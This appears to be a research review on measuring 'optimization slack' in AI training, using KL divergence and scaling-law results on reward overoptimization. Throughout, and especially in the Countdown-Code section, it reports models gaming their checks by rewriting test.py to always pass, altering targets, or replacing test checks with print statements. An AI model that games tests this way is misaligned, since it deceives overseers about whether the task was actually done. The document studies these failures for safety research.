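# Measuring Optimization Slack Relative to Task Difficulty in AI Training

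## What optimization slack is and why it might matter for proxy gaming

Optimization slack is the gap between how much optimization a training or selection process applies to an AI system and how much the system's task requires. The idea comes up in research on reward hacking, where an AI system raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Developers almost never have a perfect score to train on, so they use an imperfect stand-in, such as automated tests or a second model that grades answers. According to the slack hypothesis, the danger comes from the surplus, because optimization that the task doesn't require can go toward exploiting the stand-in's errors.

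### One task, two ways to pass

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) presents a small environment in which a model can get a high score either by solving the task or by cheating. The task, taken from the Countdown arithmetic game, is to write an expression that uses each given number exactly once and equals a target. The model receives solution.py, which holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py, which holds the function that checks the result. It can fill in the blank correctly, but it can also edit test.py so that the check always returns True, or change the target in solution.py to a number it knows how to reach.

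Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, training rewards the model only when test.py passes. The test.py score is the proxy, which training optimizes in place of what its designers want. A second score, withheld from training, checks the expression against the original numbers and target. Researchers call this kind of score the gold reward, or the true reward. Proxy gaming means earning the proxy reward without doing the intended task, and it is usually called reward hacking when it happens in reinforcement learning. Gold rewards are seldom as good as this one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that outside arithmetic, the "true" score is usually expert review or a separately written set of tests, with faults of its own.

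Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight off-the-shelf models. Two learned to game the tests, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. Roughly 1.2% of these contained a hack, because the filter had kept every solution that passed test.py. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the six that had not learned to game the tests, to 96%, and nearly all of its hacks rewrote test.py. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found its exploit without any such examples, changed the target instead of the test file.

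*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which a model replaced the checks in a test function with print statements that always pass, but acknowledges that production coding systems do not usually let a model write to its own evaluator. Khalifa and colleagues point out that other groups have documented this kind of tampering in production training runs. The case is useful here whether or not it is typical, because it is clear whether an answer was a hack.

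### How far a model has moved

A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the model's policy before the optimization being measured, so it depends on which starting point one chooses. For the Qwen 7B model, one could choose the original release or the fine-tuned version whose training had already included a few hacks, and the same final behaviour would be a different distance from each.

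The standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(π‖π0) for a new policy π and a reference π0. Suppose that on one Countdown problem the reference policy gives only two answers: the correct expression with probability 0.9 and an edited test file with probability 0.1. Training shifts the model to an even split. For each answer, divide the new probability by the old one and take the logarithm, then average the two logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

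0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats, or 0.74 bits.

(Natural logarithms give nats, base-two logarithms give bits, and one nat is 1.44 bits.) An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. If a policy always gives the same answer, its divergence is larger the less likely that answer was under the reference. Always solving the problem honestly gives a divergence of only 0.15 bits, since the honest answer was already likely, while always editing the test gives 3.3 bits.

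The number does not measure the direction in which a policy moved. Wahi gives an example with three answers, in which the reference policy is uniform, every answer is worthless under the gold reward, and the proxy wrongly rewards the second answer. A policy that moves to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has moved 0.28 nats and gives the second answer less often than the reference does. A policy that moves to 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15 has moved only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as far, but it games the proxy more because it gives that answer more often.

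### Two ways to push on a proxy

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a proxy, and it leaves the model unchanged. It draws n answers from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. If the model produces an exploit in 1% of its answers, a single draw will rarely contain it, but a batch of 100 will contain it at least once about 63% of the time. Best-of-n will then return the exploit if the proxy scores it above every honest answer. Because best-of-n can only return answers the reference policy could already produce, its exposure to a rare exploit depends, as Wahi notes, on how rare the exploit is and on n.

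Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer (for example, by running tests or comparing a number with the known solution), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes hacking in this setting as exploiting flaws in the verification procedure to get higher reward without improving on the intended task, which is what the test.py edit does.

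Khalifa and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each answer by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the scores are all zero and don't make any of those answers more or less likely.

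### Counting optimization in bits

Judging whether there is too much optimization requires a unit for it. Most later discussion starts from the one proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. The measure ranks all possible outcomes by how much the optimizer prefers them and takes the fraction that are at least as good as the one the optimizer achieved. The optimization power in bits is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. For example, reaching the second-best of eight outcomes puts the optimizer in the top quarter, which is 2 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction.

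*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of the idea, swaps the plain count for a default probability distribution, so that the measure becomes the probability of doing at least this well without the optimizer. A reference policy is a natural default of that kind. The link to best-of-n is then short. *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* considers a system that picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, assigns it −log₂ q bits, and observes that this is roughly what one gets by drawing 1/q samples and keeping the best. Picking from the top eighth is 3 bits, and so, roughly, is best-of-8. (The exact KL divergence of best-of-n is a little lower than the logarithm of n.)

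The number of bits of optimization a task requires does not measure its difficulty in the everyday sense. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, addressed there as Toby, compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce one. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the short program, and that it would be the harder one for a searcher trying strings blindly. That seems right as a defence of the definition, but it also means that the bits a task requires depend on the starting point, and a trained model is far from searching blindly.

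David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who had written together on how proxies fail, raised the same issue. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, by Manheim, quotes Garrabrant as saying that he often pictures optimization as sampling many points and keeping the best, but thinks this is a poor picture of most real optimization. Manheim's own example is gradient descent, the method behind nearly all neural-network training, which repeatedly measures the local slope and takes a step. It never ranks the whole space of outcomes, yet it reaches points that random sampling would need an astronomical number of draws to find. An optimizer can also search one small region very finely and miss a much better region that a coarser optimizer finds. Manheim writes that the coarser one is clearly more powerful, but that he does not know how to express this in Yudkowsky's terms. He adds that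 a long search does not by itself indicate over-optimization, since the search may just have been inefficient.

The discussion under Manheim's post did not settle this. One reply held that the definition still basically makes sense as a measure, even though the random-search picture behind it does not. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post drew a distinction that may be more useful, between power, which is measured from the result regardless of how the search worked, and effort, which depends entirely on the searcher and the resources each step uses. In ordinary usage, "optimization pressure" can mean either. Subtracting a required amount of optimization from an applied amount makes sense only if both are measured as power or both as effort.

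### The slack hypothesis

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) adds that how much this effect matters depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a critical level of optimization, past which optimizing an imperfect proxy further lowers true performance.

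The slack hypothesis places the turning point relative to the task's difficulty. Under this hypothesis, a system can exploit the proxy only if it has more capacity than the task requires. Slack is the optimization applied minus the optimization required. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* gives a useful example. Suppose half of all solutions to a problem are worth at least 0.99 out of 1. One bit of optimization is enough to find one of them, and a hundred more bits will hardly improve the result. The commenter argued only that the extra bits are wasted. The slack hypothesis adds the concern that, if the score has a flaw, the extra optimization might go toward exploiting it.

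In the Countdown case, the exploit can be much easier than the task, since returning True takes one line and finding the right expression can take a long search. A system at its limit may then be able to cheat but not to solve the task. This is a weakness in the hypothesis, which assumes that a system reaches the exploit after the task, with whatever capacity is left over. The hypothesis also moves from a system's capacity to the amount of optimization applied, but the two can differ. A very capable model may have had hardly any training against the proxy in question.

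Four quantities are candidates for measuring slack, or at least some part of it:

- KL divergence from the reference policy, which measures how far optimization has moved the model's behaviour.
- Bits of selection in best-of-n, which grow with the logarithm of the number of draws.
- Success-rate headroom, meaning one minus the current success rate; little headroom suggests that the task has little left to absorb.
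- Post-solution compute, the reasoning tokens or steps a model spends after it has first reached a correct answer.

The first two are measured in units of optimization. Headroom depends on both the task and the model, and post-solution compute measures effort, so neither can be used as a measure of slack without further argument.

Researchers disagree about what causes proxy gaming, and how we should expect measures of slack to relate to gaming depends on which view is right. One view is that excess pressure causes gaming, which begins when optimization continues past the point where it helps with the task. A second is that difficulty causes it, because a model games when it cannot get the reward by doing the task as intended. A third is that gaming depends on how easily a model finds an exploit and how readily training then reinforces it. With the amount of training fixed, making a task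 easier increases slack and should lead to more gaming if excess pressure is the cause, but less if difficulty is.

A measure that could help decide between them has to be computable. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems, and offered it as an ideal to approximate. KL divergence is easier to estimate, because a language model provides the probabilities of its own answers and one can average over a sample. The required optimization, the other term in the subtraction, is harder to estimate. It depends on how often the reference policy succeeds honestly, and on a hard task those successes may be too rare to appear in any practical number of samples.

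The measure also has to mean the same thing on different tasks. Three bits of slack should carry a similar risk whether the task is an arithmetic puzzle or a software repository. The ten-million-bit example is a reason to doubt that raw bits meet this requirement.

The hardest requirement for a measure of slack is that it predict gaming. A threshold chosen on one set of runs must also identify gaming in runs that weren't used to choose it. Separating finished runs is much easier, because a threshold on almost any quantity can be chosen to do it reasonably well. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning on the same problems with the same loophole, and two of them exploited it. A good measure of slack would have identified those two before training began, or at least before they started exploiting the loophole.

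## How much optimization a task requires: the minimum-divergence definition

If slack is measured in KL divergence, the amount of optimization a task requires must be a divergence too. A natural choice is the smallest divergence from the reference policy that lets the new policy reach a target success rate. For a single prompt, this minimum depends on the reference policy's honest success rate, p, and the target success rate, q.

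### The cheapest way to succeed more often

Sort all possible answers to a prompt into successes and failures. The reference policy π0 gives the successes a total probability of p, and the new policy π gives them q. The new policy may also favour different answers within each group, for instance by preferring short correct answers to long ones. KL divergence splits exactly along these lines:

KL(π‖π0) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q·K₁ + (1−q)·K₀

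Here K₁ is the divergence between the two policies' distributions over successes alone, and K₀ is the same for failures. Neither can be negative, and both are zero if the new policy keeps the relative probabilities within each group as they were. What remains is the required divergence, the least that any policy can have if it succeeds at rate q:

required divergence = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

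If p is already at least q, the required divergence is zero. Otherwise, a policy reaches the minimum by multiplying every success's probability by q/p and every failure's by (1−q)/(1−p). If the reference policy gave one correct answer three times as often as another, the new policy still does. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, describe the result as well known in the theory of belief updating, where this reweighting is called Jeffrey conditioning.

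For a model that starts at 20% and should reach 90%, the requirement is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15 nats.

Starting from 49%, the same target requires only 0.38 nats. If the target is perfect success, the second term is zero and the requirement is −ln p. The table gives the requirement in nats for a few other cases.

| Honest success rate of the reference policy | To reach 50% | To reach 90% | To reach 100% |
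|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | under 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 2.76 | 5.89 | 6.91 |

The required divergence grows with the logarithm of how rare success is. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, derive the same bound for a maths problem that a model solves about once in N attempts, as roughly q ln N minus a constant that depends on q. With a 90% target, each tenfold drop in p adds about 2.1 nats. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, fixes the divergence budget instead and finds that the highest probability a policy can give a rare action shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the action's rarity. One nat is enough to raise a 20% success rate to about 86%, a 1% rate to about 36% and a 0.1% rate to about 22%.

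### Slack as a difference

Optimization slack is then the measured divergence minus the required one:

slack = KL(π‖π0) − required divergence

Suppose training moves a model 3 nats on each of two prompts and brings it to 90% success on both. If the model started at 20% on the first prompt and 49% on the second, it has 1.85 nats of slack on the first and 2.62 on the second. This matches the intuition behind the slack hypothesis, that the same amount of optimization leaves more slack on an easier task.

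Slack still depends on the choice of q. If q is a fixed target such as 90%, slack is negative for a policy that has moved too little to reach it. If q is the success rate the policy achieved, slack can't be negative. For a policy that has improved, slack then equals q·K₁ + (1−q)·K₀, the part of the divergence that did not contribute to the success rate. For a policy that has got worse, the requirement is zero and the whole divergence is slack. In the Countdown example, the task required none of the 0.51 nats that the model moved toward editing its tests.

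### Whether training stays near the minimum

In theory, one common form of training reaches the minimum divergence exactly. Developers often train a model to maximize its reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the optimal policy for this objective. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e raised to its reward divided by β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, every success gets the same multiplier. This reweighting has the smallest divergence for the success rate it reaches, so the optimal policy has zero slack at that rate. Raising the success rate from 20% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 36, from 1:4 to 9:1, which corresponds to a β of about 0.28.

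*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that under an idealized update of this kind with a binary reward, the success rate alone is enough to track the whole course of training, and each update adds a step to its log-odds. A neural network can't adjust each answer's probability separately, though. Making one correct answer more likely also changes the probability of others, so some slack is to be expected.

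*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives evidence on how closely training follows the minimum-divergence path. It studies forgetting, the loss of older abilities when a model learns a new task, and involves no exploit. The paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of answers from an outside source. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model learned to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning used a binary success reward and no KL penalty. The team trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then compared the best combinations of new-task accuracy and performance on older tasks. At the same new-task accuracy, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

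The models trained with reinforcement learning had also moved less from the base model than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues tried two further methods on the chemistry task. Training the model only on its own correct answers gave results much like reinforcement learning, while a method that contrasted good and bad answers from outside sources behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The smaller movement therefore seems to come from learning on the model's own samples rather than from penalizing its mistakes.

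Their theorem offers a reason. A policy-gradient step with binary reward amounts to keeping the model's successful samples and moving the model toward them. The kept samples follow the nearest distribution that always succeeds, at a distance of −ln p. Under certain assumptions, repeating this step converges to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0) among all the always-successful policies the model can represent. The proof assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge is not generally true of neural networks. It also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer nonzero probability and that at least one of them always succeeds. Taken literally, these last two assumptions can both hold only if no answer is a failure, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit that training approaches.

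The clearest test used a toy problem, ParityMNIST, in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so many different output distributions are perfectly accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues found the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the pretrained network's in KL divergence and trained a network, which they called the oracle, to imitate it. The oracle forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. If KL divergence drives forgetting, then reinforcement learning came closer to the minimum than ordinary fine-tuning but did not reach it. Across methods, a quadratic function of KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting on the toy problem and 71% for language models.

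These fits use KL(π0‖π), which averages over the reference policy's answers, whereas required divergence and the theorem use KL(π‖π0), which averages over the new policy's. Raising success from 20% to 90% requires at least 1.15 nats of KL(π‖π0), the direction used for slack, and 1.36 nats of KL(π0‖π). At 99.9% success the minimums are 1.60 and 5.03 nats, and at 100% KL(π0‖π) is infinite because the new policy never gives some answers that the reference policy gives. Both directions predicted forgetting well on ParityMNIST, with R² values of 0.96 for KL(π0‖π) and 0.93 for KL(π‖π0), but the forgetting results can't simply be applied to slack.

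Later work disputes how general the pattern is. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a sequence of newer and less familiar tasks, and found that reinforcement learning still caused serious forgetting. They argue that divergence on the current task tracks forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) agrees that reinforcement learning forgets less, but offers a different explanation based on the shape of the starting policy. In its simulations, supervised fine-tuning can forget less if that policy has a single peak, while reinforcement learning forgets less if it has several. The objection from Luo and colleagues matters more for slack, because a model could stay close to the minimum on its training prompts and still have moved a long way on others.

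### When an exploit also earns the reward

So far we have counted only honest successes, but training rewards any output that passes the proxy. Suppose the reference policy passes honestly with probability p and by an exploit with probability h. The figures below are calculated from the formula above, not measured in experiments.

The way to raise the pass rate with the smallest divergence from the starting model is to multiply the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, whether or not the answer is honest. This produces more exploits in total, but they remain h/(p+h) of the passing answers, where p and h are the starting model's probabilities of an honest pass and an exploit. If p is 0.20 and h is 0.001, about 0.5% of passing answers are exploits. If the task is so hard that p is also 0.001, half of them are.

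So gaming can occur at zero slack. In the hard case, a policy that always passes must move at least −ln(0.002), or 6.21 nats. If it moves exactly that far, it has no slack relative to the score it trained on, yet it cheats half the time. Always solving the task honestly would take 6.91 nats, so the policy's slack relative to that target is −0.69 nats.

The hypothesis holds if we set q to the policy's actual honest success rate, which is 50%. Reaching that rate requires only 2.76 nats, which leaves 3.45 nats of slack, all of it used for the exploit. But computing this slack requires knowing which passing answers are honest, and anyone who knows that can count the exploits directly.

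Rao and colleagues have data that fit the two-route picture. Their formula for the share of passing answers that are false is equivalent to h/(p+h), where h is the chance that the model is wrong multiplied by the chance that the checker misses the error. They grouped maths problems by how many attempts the model needed before an answer passed, and had human experts recheck a sample of the passing answers. The experts judged 28% false on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models used as judges showed the same trend but much lower rates. The larger model judged only 12.6% false in the hardest group. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar effect in code that a model keeps rewriting until it passes the unit tests. The easy tasks are soon solved, and false passes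 are more common among the rest.

A model can have an exploit rate well above zero without having learned to edit its tests, because many of these false passes are not cheating in the ordinary sense. Rao and colleagues describe lucky guesses, which have a correct final answer but broken logic. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the wrong programs that pass the tests look like honest attempts. The paper also cites Rajan's audit of tasks from two sets used to train or test coding models, where 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong patch.

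Real training, however, doesn't have to keep the ratio fixed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, reports arithmetic experiments by Egashira in which the checker wrongly rewarded certain words. When the word was "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The minimum-divergence route to a perfect score would have kept at least 85.6% of answers correct, so training evidently diverged far more than it needed to. The damage was greater when the trigger was more common at the start and when it raised the chance of reward more. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Under the two-route model, gaming can happen without slack, but a collapse like this one involves a great deal of it.

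### What the number depends on

Prompting alone can change the required divergence, because it changes p. Lambert notes that some formatting choices can take a model's performance from 60% to nearly zero. If "nearly zero" means 1%, the divergence required to reach 90% rises from 0.23 to 3.82 nats, though neither the weights nor the underlying problem has changed. A team that measures p with a poor prompt will overstate the requirement and may find no slack where there is plenty. (Other scales of difficulty, such as the time a person needs, avoid this dependence but aren't in nats.)

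The choice of q matters most for harder tasks. Raising the target from 90% to 100% adds about 0.3 nats for a model that starts at 49%, and about 1 nat for one that starts at 0.1%. The target may also be out of reach. In an example from Russo, a policy chooses between two slot-machine arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and starts by picking each equally often. The formula gives a divergence of 0.00005 nats for going from 50% to 50.5% success. But the policy can only reach 50.5% by always pulling the better arm, which requires 0.69 nats, and no policy can reach 90%. Whenever luck affects success, as with a test that sometimes fails at random, the formula gives only a lower bound.

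If the reference policy never succeeds, the requirement is infinite. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) states a similar limit for training. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, neither sampling from that policy nor the ideal KL-penalized solution can recover it. A language model seldom gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the practical difficulty is estimating the success probability p when it is very small. If 10,000 samples contain no success, p is probably below 0.0003. Reaching 90% success then takes at least 7 nats, but the samples give no upper bound on the requirement, so they give only an upper bound on slack.

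Using the average success rate across prompts also understates what the task requires, and so overstates the slack, because the required divergence rises more and more steeply as p falls. p can vary widely between prompts. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports drawing 10,000 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and for many of them correct solutions turned up only rarely. Suppose two prompts have success rates of 39% and 1%. Their average is 20%, which gives a requirement of 1.15 nats for a 90% target. Calculated separately, the requirements are 0.57 and 3.82 nats, with a mean of 2.20. If the policy only has to average 90% across the two prompts, and so can do better on the easy one, the mean is still about 2.06 nats.

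Finally, slack includes every change that doesn't affect success. If a model opens 1% of its answers with "Certainly", regardless of whether they are right, then training it to do so every time adds 4.6 nats of divergence without changing its accuracy. All of that divergence is slack, though it may be harmless. Small changes also add up over a long answer, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens, nearly nine times the minimum needed to raise the success rate from 20% to 90%.

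A change of style that is harmless under one checker can be an exploit under another, even if its divergence from the reference policy is the same. In one of Egashira's experiments, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

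## The view that excess optimization causes gaming: evidence from KL divergence

If gaming begins only past some critical amount of optimization, a developer can use a flawed proxy safely by stopping in time.

Part of the case for this view is mathematical. A policy that has hardly moved from its reference can't be exploiting the proxy much more than the reference did. Wahi derives a limit from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result on how far averages can shift for a given KL divergence. Call the proxy score minus the gold reward the proxy's error, and suppose that the error varies by at most w across all answers. Then

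rise in the average error ≤ w × √(KL/2)

In the Countdown example, a hack earns 1 from the proxy and 0 from the gold reward, so w is 1. A policy 0.02 nats from its reference can have raised its hacking rate by at most 10 percentage points. This limit loosens quickly as the divergence grows. Raising a success rate from 20% to 90% takes at least 1.15 nats, where the limit is 76 points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing. So very small amounts of optimization are safe, but only experiments can show whether larger amounts do harm.

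### The rise and fall of gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the proxy is a reward model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Using human preferences to check the results would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models, which were language models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

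As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. The pattern is an average over many prompts, and a single prompt need not follow it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48, where zero is the starting policy's average. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times that of the sponge answer but a gold reward of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55.

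Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between methods and between proxies. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold reward grows at first, and β measures how strongly further optimization reduces the gain. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. On these curves, the whole gain is lost by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

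The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. The curve then predicted the gold rewards well when they extended the experiment to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats. This is good evidence for a regular relation between divergence and overoptimization, because a curve fitted only after the fact could have matched almost any rise and fall in reward.

### What moves the peak

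Larger proxies had a smaller β. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size, so the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxies. Proxies trained on more comparisons also gave better gold rewards, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

Gao and colleagues trace the shortfall in gold reward to two sources. If a proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score partly selects for noise that raises the score. The gold reward then rises less than the proxy score, but under their assumptions about the noise it never falls. When the gold reward does fall, they attribute this mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that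 longer is better, and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

The policy's size made less difference, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. With the same proxy, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Yet the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had thought the larger policy might overoptimize much sooner.

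"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used no KL penalty in most of its reinforcement learning runs. Adding one let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold reward at that divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. According to the paper, this finding may be sensitive to training settings.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a result that complicates the view that excess optimization causes gaming. During training, a developer can periodically reset the reference policy to the current one, so that the KL penalty covers only recent movement. In theory, k rounds of training with penalty β lead to the same policy as a single run with the weaker penalty β/k. The two approaches did earn similar proxy rewards, but resetting gave a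 much higher true reward. Two runs with similar proxy rewards can therefore differ in quality because of how the policy changed during training.

The critical divergence also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can measure optimization within one method but should not be used to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy score, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

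### The same hump without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy without a separate reward model. They use pairs of answers and make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used three such methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. It tested each method at seven settings for how far the policy could move. In place of a gold reward, it measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

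Again, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With the loosest settings, models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The evidence that quality rises and then falls therefore seems stronger than the evidence for either of Gao's formulas.

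Policy size did matter here. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, who varied the policy and the proxy separately. In DPO, the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so a larger policy may also be a better proxy.

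Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little a finite set of comparisons determines about the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first two answers, with opposite results. A policy that splits evenly between those two answers fits the data as well as any policy can, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which no one has judged. Training can therefore drift toward unjudged answers without fitting the data any worse.

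One of their findings fits poorly with the idea that shortcuts appear only under heavy optimization. They measured how well an answer's length alone explained the change in its probability, and length explained more in models that could change less during training. They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, or a small KL budget, relies more on simple features.

### Why true reward can turn downward

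*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric account of the turning point for environments with finitely many states and actions. It represents each policy as a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so the true reward and the proxy each have one direction in which they rise fastest.

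A path that starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart. Eventually the path reaches a face, which it can't cross because no policy has frequencies beyond it. The path then follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. The path can reach many faces in turn, and at each one the proxy gains less per unit of distance and the true reward becomes more likely to fall.

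The early-stopping rule follows from the same geometry. Suppose a developer knows that the two reward directions are at most θ apart. When the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it could be up to φ + θ from the true reward's direction, and if that angle passes 90°, the true reward falls. The developer should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ. If θ is 20°, the developer stops at the first turn that puts the path more than 70° from the proxy's direction. In practice, the rule uses the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which shrinks as φ grows.

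The paper tests this in gridworlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Optimization pressure here is higher when the training method favours randomness less, so it isn't measured in nats. True reward declined after an initial rise in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It gives up this much because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ, and its guarantee fails if θ is set too low.

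These experiments support the claim that a critical point can exist and that stopping before it helps. But in most cases, fully optimizing a wrong proxy produced no decline in true reward, so there was no such point. Wahi calculates a case in which the proxy overrates a worthless answer that the reference policy already gives half the time, and the true reward falls from the start. If the proxy instead overrates only rare answers, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before it falls. Whether some initial optimization is safe therefore depends on which answers the proxy scores wrongly.

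### How much optimization the data can support

A proxy trained on more data should remain reliable for longer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much longer in a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, each answer is relevant with probability p. (This p is the share of answers relevant to a prompt, and has nothing to do with the honest success rate.) The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. The optimized policy has seen M comparisons between pairs of answers and may move at most K nats from the reference. Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

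σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two limits on the gain, one of which comes from divergence. For any positive number t, a policy K nats from the reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize this bound gives σ√(2K). The square root reflects how quickly very good answers become rare under a normal distribution, and it would change if rewards had heavier tails.

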